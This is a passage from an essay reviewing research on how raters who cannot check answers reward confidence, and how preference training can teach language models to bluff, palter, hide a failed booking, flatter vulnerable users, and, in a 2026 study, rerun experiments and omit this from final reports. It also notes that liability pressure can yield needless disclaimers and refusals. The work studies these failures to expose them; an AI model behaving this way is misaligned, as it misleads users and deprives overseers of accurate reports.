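In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked paid online crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in texts by language models. The workers' agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer but only 0.64 on whether its facts were right. They also reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found when checking a sample of 300 texts themselves.

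Part of the problem seems to be that raters form an overall impression first and judge the details by it. The researchers included some answers to a different question. Raters reported more factual errors in these off-topic answers, even though whether a fact is true doesn't depend on the question.

Ordinary users also struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people models' answers with short explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the models' internal probabilities instead would have raised this to 75% to 78%, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were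 likely to be right. Those models are now old, but participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also rated correct answers as only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones, with averages of 3.77 and 3.62.

Experts do better at noticing errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten specialists who reviewed answers about scholarly papers noticed incorrect ones without being told to look for them, but this does not show how many they missed. When two people marked the errors in the same texts for *Real-World Summarization* (2025), one marked 176 and the other 154, with little overlap.

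In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. This fits the idea that people agree less when there is less to check, though they may disagree about the arts simply because their tastes differ. Agreement about law also doesn't prove that the experts were right, since all three could believe the same confident mistake.

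Raters also miss things they could have checked. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes annotators who had to report whether research papers contained certain details. When 100 of their annotations were rechecked, 26 were found to be wrong, although all 100 had passed quality control.

An experiment on medical questions shows how an AI answer can discourage checking. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people yes-or-no questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. Everyone could search the web. People without the AI reported relying on their own searches for 93% of their answers and got 74% right. For people with the AI, those figures were 19% and 64%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without it. Premise 1 therefore holds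 in a broader form than the original: raters often cannot check an answer, and even when they can, they often don't.

### Doubt costs more than confidence earns

Hosking's team also tested whether tone affects ratings. They instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, hid the instructions from the raters, and had separate groups judge the texts' quality, errors and assertiveness. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. That correlation alone is weak evidence that tone affects ratings, because good answers may sound more assertive.

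The crowdworkers' judgments about factual errors are better evidence. Crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive texts. The researchers counted fewer errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and claimed less, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more.

Raters liked plain statements better than either hedges or expressions of strong certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched datasets of human preferences for both kinds of phrase. Hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of strong certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

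But a plain statement already sounds confident. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on "I'm certain it's..." about 90% of the time, and on a plain "It's..." just as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. An assistant can therefore overstate its certainty to the designer with the non-compete clause just by leaving out its doubt.

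The differences in the preference data are small, and raters may have had a good reason for them. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and their unhedged answers 40% of the time. If a rater sees one of each and exactly one is right, it is the unhedged answer about 73% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Choosing the unhedged answer is therefore reasonable for a rater who knows nothing about employment law.

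But preferring the confident answer is a bad way to grade warnings, even though it is a sensible way to choose an answer. If both answers are wrong, the hedged one is better because it tells the user to check. Such warnings are already scarce. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. When a question left out something essential, only 6% of the attempted answers pointed this out or stated what they had assumed. If the designer forgets to mention which country's law governs her contract, the assistant may pick one without telling her.

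### AI raters

Developers also use language models as raters, which makes it easier to separate the effect of tone from that of content. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested these raters on texts with expressions of confidence or doubt that did not affect whether the answer was correct. Most of the models gave lower scores to texts that expressed doubt.

Reward models share this bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Even if hedged answers are wrong more often, that does not justify preferring the direct answer when both are wrong. The models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer was hedged. The researchers reduced the bias by adjusting the reward models.

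More capable AI raters are less swayed by irrelevant features. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much meaningless padding affected verdicts. The bias was 0.55 for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the more capable MiniMax models.

Even a rater that checks the evidence may not act on it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that inspected a database after another program had moved its contents. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still failed the program because of a false note attributed to an expert. Without the note, it passed the same work.

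### Length, polish and unnecessary treatment

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate at telling the right answer from the wrong one in a random pair was 57% with the shortest explanations and 54% with the longest. The tenant who gets nine paragraphs about her one-page lease may therefore trust them more without better reason to.

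Those participants judged how likely an answer was to be right, not which answer they preferred. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) cites earlier work linking length to human preference, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and AI raters. Fake references are especially useful for deceiving buyers of a credence good, because they look like proof that the research took place.

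People may even prefer overtreatment. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis, but one then followed medical guidelines and the other recommended unnecessary treatments that are common in India, such as antibiotics for the cold. Most participants preferred the chatbot that overprescribed.

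For another 100 people, the guideline-following chatbot added a sentence of explanation, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold, and preferences shifted towards it. The explanation may have helped people judge the advice, as when patients in China who knew the rule about antibiotics got fewer of them. It may also have worked because it sounded knowledgeable. The researchers did not test an equally confident sentence in favour of antibiotics.

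### Agreement

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user, a fault known as sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer a worker chose, though even the largest effects were only about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

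Sharma and colleagues then tested the choice directly with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access saw one answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The first two premises predict this pattern. However, each false answer was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, so it was probably more convincing than the false answers raters usually see.

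Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to sort users' claims by whether they were valid. They examined three datasets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had used. In this table, each figure is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

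| User's claim | Crowdworkers playing the user | Users voting on a public site | Annotators from five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or personal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or personal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Raters only slightly favoured agreement overall, and much of that preference was for agreeing with valid claims. But people voting on the public site favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal question, while the annotators from five countries leaned slightly against agreement in those cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the choice of raters help explain the difference. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so comparing them cannot show how much of it these two factors explain.

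Newer models get a similar reception. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. In the study, 200 people discussed policy with the model and 198 others got its feedback on their emails. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 82% on a test in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, while the model without special instructions scored 60%. Yet people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three versions, and less trustworthy than the model without special instructions.

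But the two flattering versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary model. Users seem to dislike disagreement more than they enjoy extra flattery, much as Zhou's raters disliked doubt without preferring emphatic certainty. Naveed and Fain's participants were also discussing opinions and emails, so they were not knowingly choosing a false answer over a true one.

### When people value a warning

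Kim and colleagues found that a hedge can make people more accurate but less willing to use a search engine. When the search engine began some answers with "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often (75% of the time against 81%) and got more questions right (73% against 64%). They thought no worse of its competence or honesty, but their willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" did not reduce their willingness to use it or significantly improve their accuracy.

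Some doubt can make an assistant more popular. Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with advice from a language model. Trust, satisfaction and performance were higher when the advice expressed a medium amount of uncertainty than when it expressed a lot or a little, regardless of how accurate the advice was. A company might therefore win trust by adding mild doubt to every answer, but that doubt would not help users decide which answers to check.

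A hedge is most useful when it appears only on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this ideal case by hedging only answers the researchers knew were wrong. The hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 59% to 34% and barely affected acceptance of right ones. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 fell on right answers and the benefit largely disappeared. Other warnings can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for each fragment of text made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors.

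Feedback teaches people how much to rely on a hedged answer. In another version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues told players after each round whether the AI had been right. The AI was always right when it sounded confident and always wrong when it hedged. After about 20 rounds, players relied on confident answers 99% of the time and on hedged ones about 1%. Players who saw five confident wrong answers early on still made worse decisions later, when the AI's confident answers were always right. Five right answers that were needlessly hedged did no such lasting harm.

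So an assistant that hedges honestly can earn the trust of users who later learn whether its answers were right. The designer never learns whether her clause was enforceable, so an honest hedge may just look less helpful to her.

### When premise 2 holds

The people who collect ratings can change what raters reward. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge", because a forced choice can record a preference they do not have. This would keep some guesses out of the data, if raters know when they are guessing.

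*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) goes further with a rule for comparing answers to legal questions. A correct, well-supported reply beats abstaining if the source text contains the answer, and abstaining beats any attempt to answer if it doesn't. Unlike a rule that scores a confident answer and "I don't know" equally, this one rewards a model for correctly judging whether it can answer. But to apply the rule, someone has to know what the source contains. For the designer's question, the source would have to include the relevant statutes and rulings as well as her contract.

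Premise 2 therefore holds mainly for raters who cannot or do not check, never learn the outcome, and have no instructions to reward caution. The rater with five minutes and two replies about a non-compete clause is one of them, unless she has been instructed to reward caution. Even for these raters, the evidence that they dislike visible doubt is stronger than the evidence that they like unwarranted confidence.

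## What models learn from raters who cannot check

Raters who cannot check an answer tend to mark it down for showing doubt. This affects users only if training passes the preference on to the model and the model keeps acting on it when users ask it questions. Several experiments support both steps, though one of the main ones has serious flaws. Simple arithmetic shows why a model might learn to bluff.

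### When bluffing pays

Consider a made-up scoring scheme, which illustrates the incentive and does not describe how any developer trains its models. For each question, the model either answers confidently or abstains by saying that it doesn't know. A confident answer scores 1, or 0 if the rater catches an error in it. Abstaining always scores r. Let p be the chance that the confident answer is right, and q the chance that the rater catches it if it is wrong. The confident answer loses its point only when it is wrong and the rater notices, which happens with probability q(1 − p). Bluffing therefore pays when

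1 − q(1 − p) > r.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right about the designer's non-compete clause, the rater catches 20% of wrong answers, and abstaining scores 0.6. A confident answer then scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86 on average, so bluffing scores higher than abstaining. Raters would have to catch more than 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, of wrong answers for abstaining to score higher. When they catch only 20%, even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0.8 on average, which is still more than abstaining.

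A higher score for abstaining can make up for poor checking, but only if the developer knows how often raters catch errors. If abstaining scores 0.9 and the rater catches one error in five, the model scores best by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If she catches one in ten, it scores best by answering every time, however little it knows.

The same formula gives the reward for doing research. Suppose that looking up the law would raise the model's accuracy from 30% to 90%. With a rater who catches every error, the average score for a confident answer rises from 0.3 to 0.9. With a rater who catches one error in five, it rises only from 0.86 to 0.98. Poor checking therefore encourages undertreatment (here, skipping the research) as well as overcharging.

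Training on these raters' scores also rewards persuasion, which a model can learn even when it cannot find out what the law is. If the model learns to write so smoothly that the rater catches only 10% of its errors, its average score rises from 0.86 to 0.93, the same gain it would get from halving its error rate from 70% to 35%.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that, given enough of a rater's choices, preference-based training finds the behaviour that looks best to her, which may not be the best behaviour. In their theory, the model has full information about what it did, but the rater sees only part of it and has to guess the rest, so her choices depend on how good the work looks.

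They describe two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the truly best behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the model's work looks better because the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the model makes the rater underestimate it less, but the work itself gets worse. They prove that if the best-looking behaviour is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour is not the best-looking, then the best-looking behaviour must involve at least one of these faults. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.)

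Suppose, for example, that the truly best behaviour is worth 6 but looks worth 5, while the best-looking behaviour is worth 4 but looks worth 7. A rater underestimates the first by 1 and overestimates the second by 3. Her average error can shift from underestimation towards overestimation only if she overestimates more or underestimates less.

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log of the results. If an installation fails, the log shows an error message, but the assistant can suppress it and leave the log empty. The rater then cannot tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it. If she is not suspicious enough, she prefers the empty log to the error message, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation.

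In the other example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, so the rater may think the assistant skipped it. The assistant can prove it did the work by printing a long record, which she would rather not read. If she is distrustful enough, training teaches the assistant to print the record every time, a behavior called overjustification. Making raters more suspicious is therefore not a complete solution, because it encourages long logs even as it discourages hidden errors.

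Deceptive inflation resembles undertreatment combined with overcharging, since the software does not work and the assistant gets more credit than it earned. Overjustification is closer to overtreatment. The assistant may have written nine paragraphs about the tenant's one-page lease because a short correct answer would have looked lazy. But a garage overtreats because selling an engine is more profitable than selling oil, whereas an assistant overjustifies because the rater cannot recognize good work without the extra explanation. That explanation may also be true, unlike a mechanic's claim that the car needed an engine.

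The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the model behaves in general and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. Her estimates would then be right on average, even if she couldn't observe the particular case. The drivers in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory are in this position because they can predict from the price list what the mechanic will do. Raters have no such list, and Lang and colleagues call the scenario unrealistic.

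### An assistant that hides a failed booking

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in a situation much like the hidden installation error. They based its reward on approval or disapproval from users simulated by another language model. In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant told them about the error.

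The assistant soon stopped mentioning the error. Instead, it told users the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk them out of the trip. Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often talked users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This resembles a garage that switches from overcharging to overtreatment once its customers ask for their old parts back.

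### What the shop assistant knew

A model might make a false claim because training had confused it about the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing a model's claims with its own estimate of the truth. The paper uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean statements made without regard to whether they are true. The AI assistant worked in a simulated shop, where it could see a table of each product's features but customers could see only the prices. Each customer wanted a particular feature. The table listed the cheapest product as having that feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or left the entry out.

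This is how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after training on customer satisfaction:

| What the assistant's table showed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They measured indifference to truth as 1 minus the size of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims. A score near 0 means that the claims closely follow the model's estimates, and a score near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because the score ignores the direction of the correlation. The score rose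 by 0.285 after training. The model still had much of the information about which products had the feature, but its answers reflected that information less, which is a form of what economists call overcharging in credence goods markets.

Customers gave more than 80% of the trained model's answers the top rating, although the answers misled them more often than before training. The most harmful fault after training was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, an adviser palters by mentioning a fund's strong returns and leaving out its high risks. Paltering lowered the customer's outcome by an average of 0.89, compared with 0.49 before training, on a scale where a product without the feature scores −1 and the cheapest product with it scores 1.

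### Rating the answer after the purchase

These trained models came from an earlier experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and rated the assistants. Some simulated customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, while others first chose a product and found out whether it met their requirements.

Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings steadily raised customers' satisfaction but worsened their outcomes, until they would have been better off buying nothing. Training it on ratings from customers who had seen the outcome improved both, and the average outcome ended up positive. In a study with human participants, the second method also led to better outcomes and greater satisfaction. The model trained this way also did better on a general test of truthfulness, although all its training had been about shopping.

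This comparison is the best evidence that the problem lies in what raters know rather than in preference-based training itself. Both versions were trained on preferences, but only one used preferences from customers who knew how their purchase had turned out. Knowing the outcome made the advice more like an experience good, much as Biermann and colleagues did by revealing the correct answer after every round.

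The method works well in a shop because the simulation can look up whether a television has the right screen. Simulating what happens to the designer after she joins a competitor requires judging whether her clause is enforceable, which is the question she asked. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulation can still help. As long as the simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant told the customer, the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. But if the simulation is wrong about employment law, the assistant may learn the same mistake.

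### A disputed experiment with human evaluators

Most of these experiments relied on simulated users, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had people judge the answers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference-based training.) In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need at least ten minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

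Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with one of two reward models. The general one was trained on votes from a public site where people compare chatbots, and the specific one on human judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because they had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, specific reward | Programming |
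|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers that evaluators approved (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and they spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers as on the untrained models' answers. The reading model had invented evidence even before training, but evaluators found the evidence it invented after training more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In terms of the bluffing formula, training reduced q and left p about the same.

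However, the setup gave the reading model little chance to improve p. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, so they could not tell which answer was right. The reading model saw only a short extract, which lacked the necessary information for about 86% to 88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, so it could raise its score only by arguing better.

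They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, even though the reward still came from a general model of human preferences. When they removed the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The programming task had similar problems, because the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

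Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as realistic, because human evaluators often have too little information. But their paper did not mention these limits, so it is weak evidence about training in which the model and the rater have the material they need. It is better evidence about questions that neither can answer. For example, a model whose knowledge stops before a recent ruling, trained by a rater who has not heard of the ruling, is in much the same position as the reading model.

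Nobody has repeated the human evaluation with the corrected models, so although these models are right more often, their remaining errors could still be unusually convincing. There is some reason for hope, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

### Confidence with a number attached

A reward model can also favour confidence directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The confidence scores were random, so they carried no information about the answer. The reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, whether raters had originally preferred or rejected the answer.

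The effect on the trained models is less clear. Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on six question sets. When the models answered without reasoning first, ordinary preference-based training reduced the error on four sets for Llama and increased it on five for Mistral.

After preference-based training, Llama's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions rose from 72% to 76% and its calibration error fell from 21% to 17%, but its confidence did not fall. For a model that is overconfident throughout, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus calibration error, which gives 93% before training and 94% after. By the same estimate, confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, but never by more than two percentage points. Preference-based training seems to have made these models slightly more confident when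 they were already very confident.

Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on answers that raters had preferred and low confidence on those they had rejected. Training with this reward model cut Llama's calibration error on the common-sense questions to 12%. Another method, which kept the original reward model but adjusted its scores during training, cut the error to 5%. Accuracy stayed about the same with both methods.

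Neither method needs an answer key, which would help with questions like the designer's. But both treat a rater's approval as a sign that the answer is right. If raters regularly prefer a wrong answer about non-compete clauses, these methods will teach the model to state it with high confidence. They correct the reward model's bias toward confident answers, but not the raters' mistakes about the law.

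### Other causes of the same behaviour

A model can learn to bluff without learning it from raters. Before any preference-based training, Llama3-8B had learned only to predict text and imitate example answers. At that stage, it solved 12% of a set of school mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately. Its calibration error was 86%, so its stated confidence must have averaged about 98%. People who don't know an answer rarely write one down, so the written answers a model imitates express confidence far more often than doubt.

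Tests that count only correct answers can have the same effect. On an ordinary exam, the marker catches every mistake, but a blank scores no better than a wrong answer. In the bluffing formula, this means q = 1 and r = 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Better checking does not remove this incentive unless abstaining earns some credit or wrong answers carry a penalty. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their exam results will therefore favour versions that guess, even if no rater prefers a confident tone.

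Automatic checks can be as easy to satisfy as hurried people. Wen and colleagues trained a programming model using only two easy tests and no human judgements, yet people accepted more of its wrong programs after the training. Code that passes the easy tests but fails the rest is undertreatment, whether a person or a program does the checking.

A company's instructions can also affect how often a model makes unsupported claims. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, the rate of unsupported claims rose by about 26 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As in Erlei's markets, the behaviour changed without any new training.

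To separate these causes, researchers have to compare copies of a model that differ in only one of them. The shop experiments do this by varying only the rater's knowledge. Researchers cannot separate the causes by observing a finished commercial model, because its training has combined all of them.

### Overstated results from current models

Current models still present their work as better than it is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 could invent a method for training language models. Each model could use up to 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. The paper compared their results with a recent human method that the models had not seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

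Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical experiments. Results vary a little by chance, so a useless method will look good if a researcher runs it often enough and reports the best run. The models' working notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned its repeats only in passing in its final report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own out.

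The reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods did little or built on existing work. Owen and Bye did not find the descriptions directly untrue, so the descriptions come close to what Liang and colleagues call paltering. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by rebuilding part of the human method, which had probably been in its training data, but did not mention the source.

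A reader with only the reports would have been in the designer's position. Owen and Bye could detect the overcharging because they had the working notes and could rerun the analysis, but they could not establish whether the models cheated deliberately, were confused or behaved incoherently. The task also gave the models a numerical score to improve, so the behaviour may come more from automatic rewards than from raters who like confidence.

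Poor judgement could explain some of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions and repeatedly misjudged what makes a result worth publishing. An agent with that fault might innocently oversell a minor idea. Poor judgement explains the repeated runs less well, because the notes had already described them accurately.

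### A habit or a strategy

A model that bluffs may have learned to do so with everyone, or only with users who cannot check its answers. An auditor can discover indiscriminate bluffing by asking thousands of questions with known answers, but this test could miss selective bluffing, because the model might answer honestly whenever a question looks checkable.

Under the scoring scheme, a strategy of bluffing only on hard-to-check questions can score higher than a habit of always bluffing. Suppose raters catch 10% of errors on four-fifths of the questions and 90% on the rest. As before, the model is right 30% of the time and abstaining scores 0.6. Bluffing scores 0.93 on the hard-to-check questions and 0.37 on the others. A model that always bluffs therefore averages about 0.82, while one that bluffs only on the hard-to-check questions and abstains on the others averages about 0.86. This advantage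 is small, and it requires the model to recognize which questions raters can check. Training might well stop at the habit, which is simpler and scores almost as high.

Williams and colleagues also showed that training can teach a model to treat some users differently from others. In another of their tasks, simulated users told the assistant that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Most users approved of sensible advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant, approved of encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

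That model adapted to what each user would approve of, which is different from adapting to what a user can check. It also had information about the person who would rate it. Paid raters are usually anonymous, so a model can learn only what works on them on average, unless the question itself shows how easy the answer is to check. Feedback from users carries more personal information, and it has caused problems in a commercial product, the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

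The shop assistant's behavior looks more like habit. After training, it claimed far more often that products had the requested feature, both when its table lacked the information and when the table showed that the feature was missing. But no customer could see the table, so the experiment could not show whether the assistant would have been more careful with a customer who could. The gap between Fable 5's notes and its report looks more strategic, though notes and reports differ in many other ways, and people also leave failed attempts out of reports by convention.

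A direct test would keep the question the same and change only whether the user can check the answer. Researchers could take legal questions with known answers and send each one in three versions. The user says in the first that she has the statute open and will compare it with the answer, in the second that she cannot check, and in the third something irrelevant of the same length. If the model's confident wrong answers are a habit, their share should be the same in every version, but if they are a strategy, it should be higher when the user cannot check. If the share is 20% in one version, the researchers would need about 1,100 questions in each to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 25%.

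The researchers would also have to rule out innocent explanations for a difference between versions. A considerate assistant might be more cautious with a user who cannot check, which would push the result the other way and could hide a strategy. The model might also work harder when it expects a check. That would undertreat the other users, but it would not be a lie about what the model knows. To distinguish lower effort from lying, the researchers could ask the model for its probability of being right, as Liang and colleagues did, and see whether its tone matches that estimate equally well in all versions. Because an announcement about checking may look like a test, some versions should use subtler cues, such as attaching the statute without comment.

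This would show whether a model has a strategy, but not where the strategy came from. To find that out, researchers could train two copies of an open model, each with some raters who have an answer key and some who don't. Each question would carry a neutral mark, which would show the first copy which group will judge its answer but would be random for the second. After training, researchers would give both copies new questions and switch the marks. If only the first copy bluffs when the mark indicates a rater without the key, it has learned from its raters when bluffing is safe. If both copies bluff equally under either mark, they have at most a habit of bluffing. Comparing them with a third copy, trained only by raters with the key, would show how much of that habit came from raters who could not check.

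## Liability for wrong answers, in law and in training

Liability helped buyers in the laboratory more than any other safeguard, but the software had a record of each buyer's needs and prevented sellers from undertreating her. Outside the laboratory, someone has to prove that the service failed, trace the harm to the expert and collect a payment. The designer with the non-compete clause cannot begin this process because she never learns that the answer she received was wrong. A company that trains a language model can also penalize wrong answers, and it can choose questions whose answers it already knows, but these penalties can fail for much the same reasons as a lawsuit.

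### Proof, cause and payment

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer consider liability more robust than verifiability but suspect it works better in theory than in practice. Many diseases have no sufficient treatment, and recovery from others depends partly on chance, so a patient's continued illness does not prove that the doctor undertreated him. Suppose proper treatment cures 80% of patients, undertreatment cures 50%, and doctors undertreat one patient in ten. Only about 22% of the patients who stay ill were undertreated, so if doctors had to pay for every failure, nearly four in five of the penalties would fall on doctors who had treated the patient properly.

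A repaired car may run well when its owner collects it and show the old symptoms a few weeks later. A guarantee that ends when the owner collects the car would not cover this, but one that lasts a year would also cover faults unrelated to the mechanic's work. It might also encourage the owner to neglect the car, since someone else would have to fix it.

Some guarantees work without a court. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Bester and Dahm (2018) in which only the customer can see whether the cheap treatment worked. If she reports that it failed, the expert must provide the expensive one for free. At a fixed price she has no reason to lie, because a second treatment is worth nothing to her if she is already cured, and the expert bears the cost of his own mistakes. The guarantee works less well when waiting hurts the customer, because she then bears part of the loss. An AI assistant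 can redo an answer in seconds, so waiting is hardly a problem, but the designer would have to know that the user's answer needed redoing.

Research could be worthwhile for an AI company even if it rarely had to pay for wrong answers, because research by a model is cheap. Suppose that a wrong answer costs the designer $20,000, and that $1 of computing can cut the model's chance of error from 70% to 10%. If the company paid for every error, the research would save it 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000 on average. The company would still break even if it paid for only one error in 12,000.

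However, the company can have the model tell the designer to consult a lawyer, which costs nothing and leaves her with no wrong answer to sue over. Similarly, doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests because a patient can sue over a missed disease but rarely over a needless scan. Weak liability may therefore produce more disclaimers and refusals rather than more research.

### A chatbot that cost its owner C$650

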